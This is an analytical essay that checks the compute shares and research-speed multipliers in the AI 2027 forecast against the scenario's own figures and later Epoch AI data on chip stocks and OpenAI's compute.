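By the story's percentages, DeepCent has 75% of Chinese compute, or 7.5% of the world's, which gives OpenBrain an advantage of 2.7 to 1. DeepCent would have to use every AI chip in China for the story's 2 to 1 ratio to be right. A chart in the web edition of *AI 2027* shows the zone growing to 70% of Chinese compute by December 2027, so some of the country's chips are still elsewhere then.

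OpenBrain's advantage appears smaller when calculated from the chip counts. If China has 8.3 million H100e, DeepCent's 75% share of them is about 6.2 million, or 9% of the world's stock. OpenBrain's 20% of the world's stock is 14 million, which is 2.2 times as much. If OpenBrain instead has the 12 million on Dean's path, it has 1.9 times as much as DeepCent.

The zone's growth also fits the larger Chinese total better. The zone gains 3 million H100e between February and August. If China had only 10% of the world's compute in August, or 7 million H100e, the whole country would have gained only 2 million in that time. DeepCent would have had to move some chips to the zone from other sites, but the story attributes the zone's growth to new chips. A ratio of about 2 to 1 is therefore defensible only if China has more than the 10% that the main text gives it.

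In the AI Futures Project's follow-up post, China instead has 15% of the world's compute, with 10 of those 15 percentage points pooled in a single national project, and the leading American project has 15–20%. The 10% is then DeepCent's share rather than China's, and the leading American project has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as DeepCent. That would explain the 2 to 1 ratio, but it contradicts the story's statement that China as a whole has 10%.

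All these ratios assume that the merger happens. The post assumes that China pools almost all its compute by 2027, American companies barely pool theirs, and the United States continues to enforce its export controls poorly. It calls these assumptions conservative, meaning generous to China. Without a merger, each of the Big Four would own about 2% of the world's compute in 2027 if they split their 8% equally, and OpenBrain would have around 10 times as much as any one of them. The merger therefore affects the ratio much more than whether China has 10% or 13% of the world's compute.

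Even a complete merger wouldn't make DeepCent's chips as easy to use as OpenBrain's. DeepCent needs more of them for the same processing power, and they come in several incompatible types, which makes them harder to connect. Chips from other makers can't use CUDA, the software most AI developers use to program Nvidia's chips. In the story, DeepCent uses the stolen Agent-2 to work on these problems, and within a month or so its chips are only marginally less productive than American ones. If the work took longer, the gap in useful compute would be wider than the gap in H100e.

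### The objection about Huawei

Soon after AI 2027 came out, a reader objected that Dean's section on chip production ignores China. That is largely true, since the section doesn't estimate how many chips Chinese factories could make. Dean mentions Chinese production only in the section on distribution, noting that the manufacturer SMIC is expanding but remains years behind.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked 910Cs, prompted the objection. Patel and colleagues described the system two weeks after the scenario was published. It has almost twice the processing power of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system of 72 linked chips, and 3.6 times as much memory. Each Huawei chip has only a third of the performance of its Nvidia counterpart, but the system uses five times as many. Linking so many chips closely matters for large reasoning models, which have to be spread over many chips to run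 quickly.

Huawei's CloudMatrix uses 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's system, or about 2.5 times as much per operation. Patel and colleagues don't think this holds China back, because China has plenty of power and is short of silicon instead. They consider Huawei's way of linking chips arguably a generation ahead of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* is less favorable, saying that the network has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's and that the common AI software supports it less well.

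The AI 2027 side replied that the forecast did include Huawei's chips in its estimate of China's share, along with smuggled and legally imported ones. The mid-2026 count supports this, since more than half of China's gain comes from Huawei. The AI 2027 side also argued that CloudMatrix is about half as cost-efficient as the systems American companies can buy, and that those companies invest four to five times as much as their Chinese counterparts.

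The follow-up post explains these numbers. CloudMatrix needs roughly twice the processor wafer area and twice the memory area for the same performance, which might double its manufacturing cost. The AI Futures Project estimates that export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies by a smaller amount, about 60%, because they can still get some foreign chips. It also cites public reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025.

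American companies spend four times as much as China, and China pays 60% more for the same compute, so American companies gain 6.4 times as much new compute. If China bought only Huawei chips at twice the cost, the ratio would be 8 to 1. The post estimates the existing gap at 5 to 1, so by these numbers the gap would slowly widen, although the post concludes that it will stay the same size. The numbers fit the story's shares rather well, with 70% for American companies and 10% for China.

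Cost is a weaker constraint on China than the supply of parts. A government that treats AI as a national priority could pay twice the price and quadruple its spending, and the Chinese government in AI 2027 might well do so, but it couldn't quickly obtain the parts. When CloudMatrix appeared, Huawei depended on TSMC for most of its processors and on Samsung for most of its memory. It had bought about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through another company, Sophgo, in violation of American export controls. RAND estimates that the resulting dies provided as much compute as a million H100s, nearly as much as Dean thought all of China was using at the end of 2024. China couldn't count on another lapse in enforcement that large.

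Patel and colleagues were more optimistic than Dean about Chinese factories. They expected SMIC to be able to process nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and thought it could produce large numbers of 910Cs if it made fewer defective chips. But each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and they judged the Chinese memory maker CXMT to be a year away from producing it in reasonable volume.

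For DeepCent to match OpenBrain's 14 million H100e while using 75% of China's compute, China would need about 19 million H100e. That is over 10 million more than the story's figures imply, or roughly 13 million extra 910Cs, and the memory for those extra chips would take eight times Huawei's stockpile. A smaller undercount of four million 910Cs, or about 3 million H100e, would still cut OpenBrain's advantage from 2.2:1 to around 1.7:1.

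The omission is a flaw in the supplement, but China could catch up by August 2027 only if Dean had underestimated Chinese production enormously. Epoch AI now expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, with memory as the main constraint. The objection is stronger over a longer period. The AI Futures Project thinks China might make large numbers of advanced chips with its own technology by the early 2030s if export controls stay as leaky as they are. It agrees that China would be in a strong position if the decisive years of AI development come that late.

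## How did the compute shares become research speedups?

OpenBrain's share of the world's compute determines how many chips it has, and the chips determine how many AI researchers it can run. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the research multipliers separately for each level of AI ability, mostly from judgement and small surveys, rather than calculating them from the number of chips or AI researchers. AI 2027 doesn't explain DeepCent's multiplier of 10 in the story or in either supplement, so its origin has to be reconstructed.

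### From chips to AI researchers

Dean projected that the leading company would use an average of 7 million H100e in the first quarter of 2027 and 15 million in the last. In his projection, 6% of this compute goes to running AI researchers throughout the year, while the share for experiments grows from 14% to 35%.

| 2027 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (H100e) | 7M | 9M | 12M | 15M |
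| Compute for running AI researchers (H100e) | 400K | 600K | 800K | 1M |
| Share of compute for experiments | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Compute for experiments (H100e) | 1.0M | 1.9M | 3.4M | 5.3M |
| Copies of the AI | 300K | 400K | 500K | 600K |
| Speed of each copy (tokens per second) | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Progress multiplier | 4 | 10 | 50 | 2,000 |

(The compute for experiments is the total multiplied by the share. Dean rounds the compute for AI researchers up in the later quarters.)

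To estimate the number of copies, Dean imagined a chip the company might design for itself by 2027, with 100 times the processing power of an H100 and 200 times the memory bandwidth. Bandwidth matters because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token (word fragment) it produces. Copies on the same chip can share one reading of the parameters, but each needs memory for its own text, so adding copies to a chip makes each one slower.

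With 1,000 of these chips, the company could run 440,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion parameters at 45 tokens a second. If it spread each instance of the model over ten chips instead, it could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Dean expected the company to balance the number of copies against their speed. For early 2027, when the company would have about 4,000 such chips for this purpose, he settled on 300,000 copies at nearly 20 times the speed of human thought.

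*AI 2027* has 300,000 copies running at 50 times human speed in September, compared with 500,000 at about 27 times in Dean's third quarter. The total amount of thinking is about the same.

Between the first and last quarters, OpenBrain's total compute roughly doubles, its compute for experiments grows fivefold, and its AI researchers produce almost four times as many tokens, but the multiplier grows 500-fold. Most of that increase has to come from better AI researchers rather than more chips or copies. Dean's table lists the multipliers with levels of ability: "superhuman coder" for the first two quarters, "superhuman AI researcher" for the third and "artificial superintelligence" for the last.

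Compute does matter for reaching these levels. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder as an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same conditions for all research work. OpenBrain's AI workforce, equivalent to 50,000 such workers, is about 30 times its expected number of human researchers. A company with too few chips would not reach a level, but extra chips don't raise the multiplier attached to it.

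DeepCent probably has enough chips to run a large AI workforce. If it has half of OpenBrain's 12 million H100e and also uses 6% of them to run AI researchers, those researchers would have 360,000 H100e, not far below what OpenBrain uses to run 300,000 copies in early 2027. DeepCent would run fewer copies because it doesn't have OpenBrain's specialised chips, but a shortage of AI researchers doesn't obviously explain its lower multiplier.

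### Where 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 come from

For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would go about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up much less, because teams would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. They therefore asked how much a team could get out of the same chips if code cost it almost no time:

- It could put all its chips on the most urgent project, since it would no longer have to wait for code between experiments (1.5 to 3 times as fast).
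- It could run smaller experiments where possible (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could waste less compute on bugs and on experiments that have clearly failed (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could run more elaborate experiments that test several things at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).

They also allowed for a loss of up to 20% because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. These factors multiply to 5.8, which they lowered to 5, describing the result as just a guess.

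The multiplier of 25 is for a superhuman AI researcher, which OpenBrain achieves in August 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated it in three ways. Extending their list of factors from coding to all research gave 417, which they thought was too high, although the same approach had given them the multiplier of 5. They relied on the other two methods, which gave 26 and 24.

The estimate of 26 starts with a company whose researchers suddenly work 30 times as fast, then adds the other advantages of AI researchers one at a time.

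| Change | Factor | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast, with the same chips | 7 | 7 | Polls about compute, adjusted by judgement |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3 | 21 | Brainstorming |
| All are as good as the company's best | 2.5 | 52 | Survey of 8 people |
| Copies share the same blind spots | about 0.5 | 26 | A "wild" guess |

The speedup of 30 shrinks to 7 because the number of chips stays the same. Someone who thinks 30 times as fast has only a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers with a tenth of their compute would keep 40% of their pace. If research pace is proportional to compute to the power b, that means

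0.1ᵇ = 0.4, so b ≈ 0.4

This is the compute exponent used to calculate the 25. It implies that research with a thirtieth of the compute would run at about 26% of the pace, so the speedup should be 30 × 0.26, or nearly 8. They calculated 22% from the same formula, apparently through an arithmetic error, and so got 7. Correcting it would raise the 26 to about 29, a small change compared with their 90% interval of 8 to 139.

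Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 40% by lowering a poll's median answer of 60%, because they thought researchers at frontier companies depended more on compute than the people polled. The 60% came from a Slack poll that asked six AI safety researchers how fast their research would go, relative to their current pace, with a tenth of the compute. Their answers ranged from 20% to 100%. When asked how much faster it would go with ten times as much compute, they gave a median of 1.18 times. In an informal Twitter poll, 185 people also answered the question about ten times as much compute, and their median was in the range of 1.2 to 2 times.

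These answers imply different exponents. Keeping 60% of the pace with a tenth of the compute gives 0.22, while going 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute gives 0.07. Losing compute apparently hurts these researchers more than gaining it helps. The question about losing compute is more relevant to DeepCent, which has less compute than OpenBrain. But nobody asked what would happen with half the compute, and all the answers come from people working at human speed.

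To estimate the effect of skill, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go at a company where everyone was as good as its best employee than at one where everyone was as good as its median employee. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing the answers. They used the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5, because a real company already has some people above the median.

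The two forecasters also disagreed about how to count AIs that work around the clock. Lifland would have used 10 instead of 7 for the initial speedup, which would raise the 26 to about 37. Kokotajlo preferred 7.

The estimate of 24 comes from interviews in March 2024 with five current or former employees of frontier AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. The interviewees expected AI progress to speed up by between 1.5 and 20 times, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average, since faster algorithms speed up only half of AI progress, and multiplied the result by the same 2.5 for skill.

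Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, but the agreement depends partly on an adjustment they made to only one of them. The interviews were about copies of every employee, which would preserve the staff's variety, whereas superhuman AI researchers would mostly be copies of one another. If Kokotajlo and Lifland had halved the interview result to account for this, as they did in the other estimate, they would have got about 12. That is close to DeepCent's multiplier in the story, so the uncertainty in OpenBrain's 25 is at least as large as the difference between the two projects.

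The multipliers above 25 depend on research taste, which is the ability to choose the right experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *AI 2027* explains in a note that research is so short of compute by this point that speeding it up much further requires better taste than any human has. In the survey of eight people, the median estimate was that taste alone made the best employees 3.25 times as productive as the median ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland defined a superintelligent AI researcher as two gaps of this size above the best human. Since 3.25² is about 10, its multiplier is 25 × 10, or 250. For artificial superintelligence they guessed another factor of 8, which gives 2,000.

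*TasteVal* (2026) provides some direct evidence on taste. It compares AI models with human experts and expresses better taste as a multiplier on the compute available for experiments. Since GPT-5.2, this multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on Epoch AI's index of general capability. This supports the assumption that taste improves as AIs become more capable, but the figure of 250 also depends on taste improving well beyond the best humans and on that improvement carrying over from a test to frontier research.

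Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the multipliers, then used them as inputs to a simulation of how quickly AI would move from one milestone to the next. The GitHub user uvafan published the code as *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, and it runs on parameters that users enter. The simulation keeps compute fixed at the level the company had when it trained its superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland list growth in training and experiment compute among the things they had no time to model. The doubling of OpenBrain's compute during 2027 therefore has no effect on their takeoff forecast. Neither supplement gives a formula for turning a share of compute into a multiplier.

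The AI Futures Project has since revised its method. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines the timelines and takeoff forecasts in one model. When released in December 2025, it predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because it assumed smaller research speedups before that point.

### What a multiplier measures

The takeoff supplement also defines the multiplier formally, and more strictly than the story does. It compares two versions of a project, one that uses AI as normal and one that can't use AI to speed up its research. The second version can still use AI in fixed roles, such as generating training data or being the subject of an experiment. Neither version can add more than about 1% to its compute. If the second version needs N weeks to make as much algorithmic progress as the first makes in one week, the multiplier is N.

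An appendix adds that only the AIs come from the company the multiplier is for. Both versions always have OpenBrain's staff and compute, which are projected from past growth, ignoring research automation.

Under this definition, DeepCent's multiplier of 10 means that OpenBrain's staff, using OpenBrain's chips, would make progress ten times as fast with DeepCent's AIs as with no AI help. DeepCent's own chips aren't part of the calculation, so its compute deficit can lower its multiplier only by leaving it with worse AIs.

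Kokotajlo and Lifland chose this rule because the alternatives gave odd results. If each company were its own baseline, a company could raise its multiplier without improving its AIs by laying off researchers whom AI had made redundant, because it would then get less done without AI. Extra chips would also raise the multiplier, because AIs can use large amounts of compute better than humans can. They called their rule the least bad solution they had found and acknowledged that it made the multiplier less relevant to any particular company.

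To compare how fast two projects really improve their algorithms, one then has to add the effect of compute:

DeepCent's pace ÷ OpenBrain's pace = (10 ÷ 25) × effect of having half the compute

With the authors' exponent of 0.4, halving compute reduces the pace of research to 76%. DeepCent's weaker AIs multiply that by a separate factor of 0.4, so DeepCent would move at about 30% of OpenBrain's pace, rather than the half given in the story. Most of the gap would come from the weaker AIs, while the story attributes it mainly to compute.

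The team may not have applied the formal definition when writing the story. The main text of *AI 2027* explains the multiplier only by comparing a company's progress with and without AI. But two other passages suggest that multipliers depend on the AIs and not on their owner's chips. One is set in early 2026, when Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster. The story says that China, which has much less compute, could speed up its own research by nearly 50% if it stole the model.

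The other passage is in the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning humans can follow. Agent-4 could speed up research 70-fold, but Safer-1 speeds it up only 20-fold, even though OpenBrain has lost no chips and is about to gain a great many.

### Three explanations for DeepCent's 10

In AI 2027, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute, progresses at half its pace, lags it by two months and has 40% of its research multiplier. The explanations below are reconstructed from these figures and are not the authors' own.

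| Explanation | DeepCent's pace relative to OpenBrain's | DeepCent's multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| *Figures in the story* | 50% | 10 |
| Pace is proportional to compute | 50% | 12.5 |
| DeepCent's AIs are two months behind | about 40%, averaged since February | 10 |
| Compute exponent of 0.4, with AIs weak enough to give half the pace | 50% | about 16 |
| Compute exponent of 0.4, with AIs that have a multiplier of 10 | 30% | 10 |

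**Pace is proportional to compute.** This is the simplest way to read the sentence about the compute deficit. But half of 25 is 12.5, not 10. For compute alone to turn a ratio of 2 to 1 into a ratio of 25 to 10, the exponent would have to be

log 2.5 ÷ log 2 ≈ 1.3

With an exponent above 1, doubling the compute would more than double the pace, which is hard to believe. Such an exponent would also be much higher than the 0.4 that the authors used to derive the 25. Even the researcher in the Slack poll who depended most on compute expected to keep 20% of their pace with a tenth of the compute, which implies an exponent of 0.7.

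(If DeepCent has only 7.5% of the world's compute, as the story's note on centralisation implies, proportionality gives a multiplier of 9.4. That is close to 10, but DeepCent's pace would then be 38% of OpenBrain's instead of half.)

An exponent near 1 is more plausible than the polls suggest, though, because compute should matter more once research labour is abundant. Human researchers who lose most of their chips can think longer about each experiment. A company with hundreds of thousands of fast AI researchers has probably already gained most of the benefit of extra thought, so losing chips would slow its research more.

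How much more depends on how well research labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that labour replaces compute easily in its baseline model, but hardly at all in a second model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. If the second model is right, a project with plenty of AI researchers would move at nearly half the pace with half the chips. The evidence was still mixed in September 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

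**DeepCent's AIs are two months behind.** DeepCent's multiplier in August 2027 is 10, exactly what OpenBrain's was in June. Explaining the multiplier by this lag also fits the formal definition, in which a project's multiplier depends only on its AIs.

A two-month lag is also roughly consistent with DeepCent moving at half OpenBrain's pace. Both projects have the same model in February, when China steals Agent-2. OpenBrain then takes four months to reach a multiplier of 10, and DeepCent takes six. The story gives OpenBrain multipliers of 3 in January, 4 in March, 10 in June and 25 in August. If the multiplier rises smoothly between those dates, OpenBrain makes about 56 months' worth of human-only progress between February and August, including 23 months' worth before June. If DeepCent's algorithms in August are as good as OpenBrain's were in June, DeepCent has made 23 ÷ 56, or about 40%,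 as much progress as OpenBrain since the theft, which the story could easily have rounded to half.

DeepCent's own research would have to be somewhat slower than this, because a spy also gives it some of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets. The lag alone doesn't show whether DeepCent fell two months behind because it had fewer chips, because it took time to get a stolen model running well on a mixture of chips, or because two months suited the plot.

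Less compute and weaker AIs both slow DeepCent down. With the exponent of 0.4, half of OpenBrain's compute gives DeepCent 76% of OpenBrain's pace. For DeepCent to move at half of OpenBrain's pace, its AIs would also have to be about two thirds as useful as OpenBrain's, since 0.76 × 0.66 = 0.5. DeepCent's multiplier would then be about 16 instead of 10.

This explanation describes research most realistically, and it uses the authors' own estimate of how much compute matters. But it doesn't reproduce the story's numbers. To get both half the pace and a multiplier of 10, DeepCent would need some advantage over OpenBrain to offset its compute deficit, such as being able to copy ideas instead of discovering them.

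The 10 most likely comes from the lag, which gives that number without any adjustment. "Half the pace" looks like a rough statement about compute that somebody wrote separately. If so, changing DeepCent's share of world compute wouldn't change its multiplier by any fixed rule, and one would have to estimate how the new share affected the lag.

### Taking over rivals' datacentres

In the story, the White House's plan to raise OpenBrain's compute share to 50% by seizing its American rivals' datacentres is one more test of how compute affects research speed. The plan relies on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry. *AI 2027* notes that the takeover would be a legal and political nightmare if the companies' leaders resisted.

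In the slowdown ending, the government carries out a version of the plan. In November 2027, the leaders of the five largest trailing companies agree to it in return for a place in the merged project, and their companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The project then has 50% of the world's compute, out of a US total of 70%. The rest of the US compute is in small clusters, runs critical services or would be too hard to secure.

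OpenBrain now has 2.5 times as much compute. If research speed were proportional to compute, its research would go 2.5 times as fast, but with an exponent of 0.4 it would go only 1.4 times as fast. That is still a large gain for a company in a close race, but much smaller than the gain from a better model. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 in the two months before August without any takeover. By the formal definition of the multiplier, the takeover wouldn't change it at all.

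The later multipliers in the two endings are also not proportional to compute. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent, but in February 2028 its multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind by November 2027. If its AIs are as good as OpenBrain's were in August, they have a multiplier of 25, while OpenBrain has reached a level that Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned a multiplier of 250.

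| Date | OpenBrain's compute relative to DeepCent's | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Exponent needed if compute alone explained the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 2 times | 25 | 10 | 1.3 |
| November 2027 (race ending) | 2 times, if unchanged since August | 250 | 25, inferred from the lag | 3.3 |
| February 2028 (slowdown ending) | 5 times | 200 | 150 | 0.2 |

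No plausible link between compute and multipliers could produce all three rows. A lag in AI ability between the two projects explains them much better. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends the autumn working on safer but weaker models, so the two projects have AIs of similar ability in December, and OpenBrain's lead is still small in February. In the race ending, OpenBrain never slows down, and AI is improving so quickly by then that a project three months behind has AIs a tenth as useful for research.

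In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's advantage in research pace would be larger than the ratio of the two companies' multipliers, 200 to 150. With an exponent of 0.4, five times as much compute would make OpenBrain's research 1.9 times as fast as DeepCent's even if their AIs were equally good. Its better AIs would increase that to about 2.5 times. American cyberattacks and DeepCent's precautions against them slow DeepCent by 25% in December and 40% by February. If the multiplier of 150 doesn't already include this slowdown, OpenBrain would be improving its algorithms about four times as fast as DeepCent by February.

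## Does later data support the leading American company's share?

So far the forecast has held up well. OpenAI used about 11% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, a little more than the 9% Dean projected for the leading company. It is probably ending 2026 with between 12% and 17%, compared with his projection of 14%. The world's compute stock is also close to his forecast. His forecast of who would own the chips was less accurate, but that matters less because the leading developers rent nearly all of theirs. The 20% share is a forecast for 2027, so nobody can check it yet.

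### The world's compute stock

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. The higher figure assumes that chips start running three months after delivery, and the lower figure assumes six. CoreWeave needed about three months to install chips in the spring of 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, so the higher figure is more plausible. Dean was counting chips in use, so his 18 million was probably about an eighth too high.

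Dean's forecast came that close partly because he started too high and then expected too little growth, and the two errors cancelled out. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies that chipmakers had sold only about 6.7 million H100e by the end of 2024. Dean estimated that 8.5 million were in use by then.

No count exists yet for the end of 2026, but it can be estimated from sales. According to Epoch AI, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total for the largest chipmakers, so those chipmakers together shipped about 4.5 million. The table projects quarterly sales from there, assuming they keep growing 2.5x a year.

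| World stock (H100e) | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Chips sold | 20M | 53M | 136M |
| Chips running, if installation takes three months | 16M | 42M | 108M |
| Chips running, if installation takes six months | 12M | 33M | 85M |

Nvidia's revenue roughly supports that growth rate. Its data-centre revenue was 75% higher in the quarter ending January 2026 than a year earlier, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 75% more spending should buy about 2.3 times the compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the past year's growth in compute capacity a little higher, at 2.6 times.

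The 2027 column is much less certain. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing, though it isn't statistically significant and could just be a lull between chip generations. Its sales data didn't yet include Nvidia's new Rubin chips. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in a single quarter, to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026.

### Two versions of an H100-equivalent

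Epoch AI and Dean both count in H100-equivalents, but they convert chips differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares how many operations chips can perform each second on 8-bit numbers. Dean uses Total Processing Performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so he divides by roughly 15,800 (1,979 × 8) to get H100-equivalents.

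For most chips the two methods give the same value, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Google's TPU v4 is an exception because it is no faster at 8 bits than at 16. It counts as 0.14 H100e by Epoch AI's method and 0.28 by Dean's. Epoch AI's method therefore makes the world's stock look slightly smaller, but its sales records contain only about 36,000 H100e of TPU v4s, so doubling their value would barely change the total.

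Dean's performance threshold has a larger effect in the opposite direction, because it excludes Nvidia's H20 and Google's TPU v5e, which Epoch AI includes. Those two chips came to about 600,000 H100e by the end of 2024, or 3% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also leaves out the smaller chipmakers, which lowers its total, and doesn't subtract retired chips, which raises it. These effects are all small compared with the uncertainty about how many chips are running.

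### How much the leading companies use

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its computing capacity over time. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power in late 2023, and this roughly tripled in each of the next two years, to 0.6 GW and then 1.9 GW. To estimate the number of chips from this, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips each year that Nvidia was selling, and divides the added power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power for servers and networking. This gives 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025.

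As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of spending on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices, which gave 1.64 million H100e. The main risk is that the 1.9 GW might include cooling and other overheads, in which case OpenAI had little more than 1 million H100e. Epoch AI gives this only a 10% chance.

The evidence for the other companies is weaker. The figure for Anthropic comes from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI estimates how many chips the parent company owns and then how many of them its frontier lab gets, which involves a lot of guesswork. DeepMind's share of Google's running chips could be anywhere from 32% to 67%.

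Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the estimates in the second column below. The third column is each estimate divided by 16 million H100e.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (90% interval) | Share of running chips | Dean's estimate for end of 2024 | Dean's forecast for end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74M (1.25M–2.19M) | 11% | 5% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58M (1.01M–2.55M) | 10% | 6% | 16% |
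| Anthropic | 1.19M (0.84M–1.72M) | 7% | 4% | 11% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00M (0.61M–1.64M) | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62M (0.55M–0.70M) | 4% | 2% | 9–12% |

If only 12 million H100e were running, every share in the third column would be a third larger, so Epoch AI gives OpenAI a range of 10% to 15%. Dean projected 1.6 million H100e for the leading company in this period, which is within 10% of the estimate for OpenAI.

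These figures leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25% and its share to 14%. But OpenAI can't move those chips to research, so it makes sense to exclude them when estimating research speed.

The leading company's share of compute is slightly ahead of the forecast, but OpenAI uses less of its compute for research and training than Dean expected. Epoch AI found that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the rest for serving customers. Dean had expected the leading company to use only 30% for customers and another 2% for monitoring. By his figures, it would have had about 1.1 million H100e for research and training, while OpenAI had around 0.9 million.

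### OpenAI's compute in 2026 and 2027

The evidence for later dates is mostly about power and money. Dean's power figures for 2025 and 2026 in this table are his worldwide forecast multiplied by the leading company's share, and the 10 GW for 2027 is his own figure.

| End of year | Dean's share for the leading company | Later evidence on OpenAI's share | Dean's power for the leading company | Later evidence on power |
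|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9% | 10–15% | 1.4 GW | OpenAI: 1.9 GW |
| 2026 | 14% | 12–17% | 4 GW | OpenAI and Anthropic: 5–6 GW each (outside forecasts) |
| 2027 | 15–20% | Not yet known | 10 GW | OpenAI: "low double-digit" GW (its own forecast) |

The 12–17% range for 2026 comes from three rough estimates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in testimony that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. Three times the compute would be 5.2 million H100e, or 12% of the 42 million probably running at the end of the year. If OpenAI reaches 5.5 GW and fills the added capacity with Nvidia's GB300s, it will have about 5.9 million, or 14%. Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in May and expected roughly fourfold growth, which would give 7 million, or 17%. Dean's projection was 5.3 million.

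His financial forecasts also look good. He expected the leading company to spend $16 billion on compute in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. He also expected the leading company to bring in $45 billion in revenue in 2026. Anthropic was reportedly approaching that annual rate by May, after starting the year at $9 billion, according to Epoch AI.

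Power is ahead of the forecast in every year, but a gigawatt supports less compute than Dean assumed. OpenAI had about 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt at the end of 2025. For the end of 2027, Dean gives the leading company 15 to 20 million H100e on 10 GW, or at least 1.5 million per gigawatt. His 10 GW includes power for cooling, which OpenAI's published figures probably leave out, so the gap may be larger.

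Epoch AI suggests 12 GW as an example of what "low double-digit" might mean. At OpenAI's 2025 efficiency, 12 GW would support 11 million H100e, or 11% of Dean's world stock for 2027. To reach 20 million, OpenAI would need almost 1.7 million H100e per gigawatt across all its data centres. The GB300 provides about 1.1 million, so whether OpenAI reaches 20 million depends heavily on how efficient the Rubin chips are and how early in 2027 it gets them.

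The leading company's share looks better supported if recent growth continues. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. At those rates, OpenAI's share would rise by a third each year, from 11% to 14.5% at the end of 2026 and 19% at the end of 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share would go from 18% to about 33%, close to the 31% Dean gave them.

Growth like that can't last long, because the two companies would soon be using most of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that if they started with a combined 20% and kept growing a third faster than the rest of the industry, they would have about 80% within five years. Their compute could then grow only as fast as chip production. That limit would come after 2027, so it isn't evidence against the 20% figure.

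### Contracts and chips in use

Companies announce far more compute than they use, and news reports often confuse the two. Anthropic is the clearest case, with about $145 billion of disclosed commitments in its agreements with Amazon, Google and SpaceX, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. At that rate, the commitments would cover about three and a half years.

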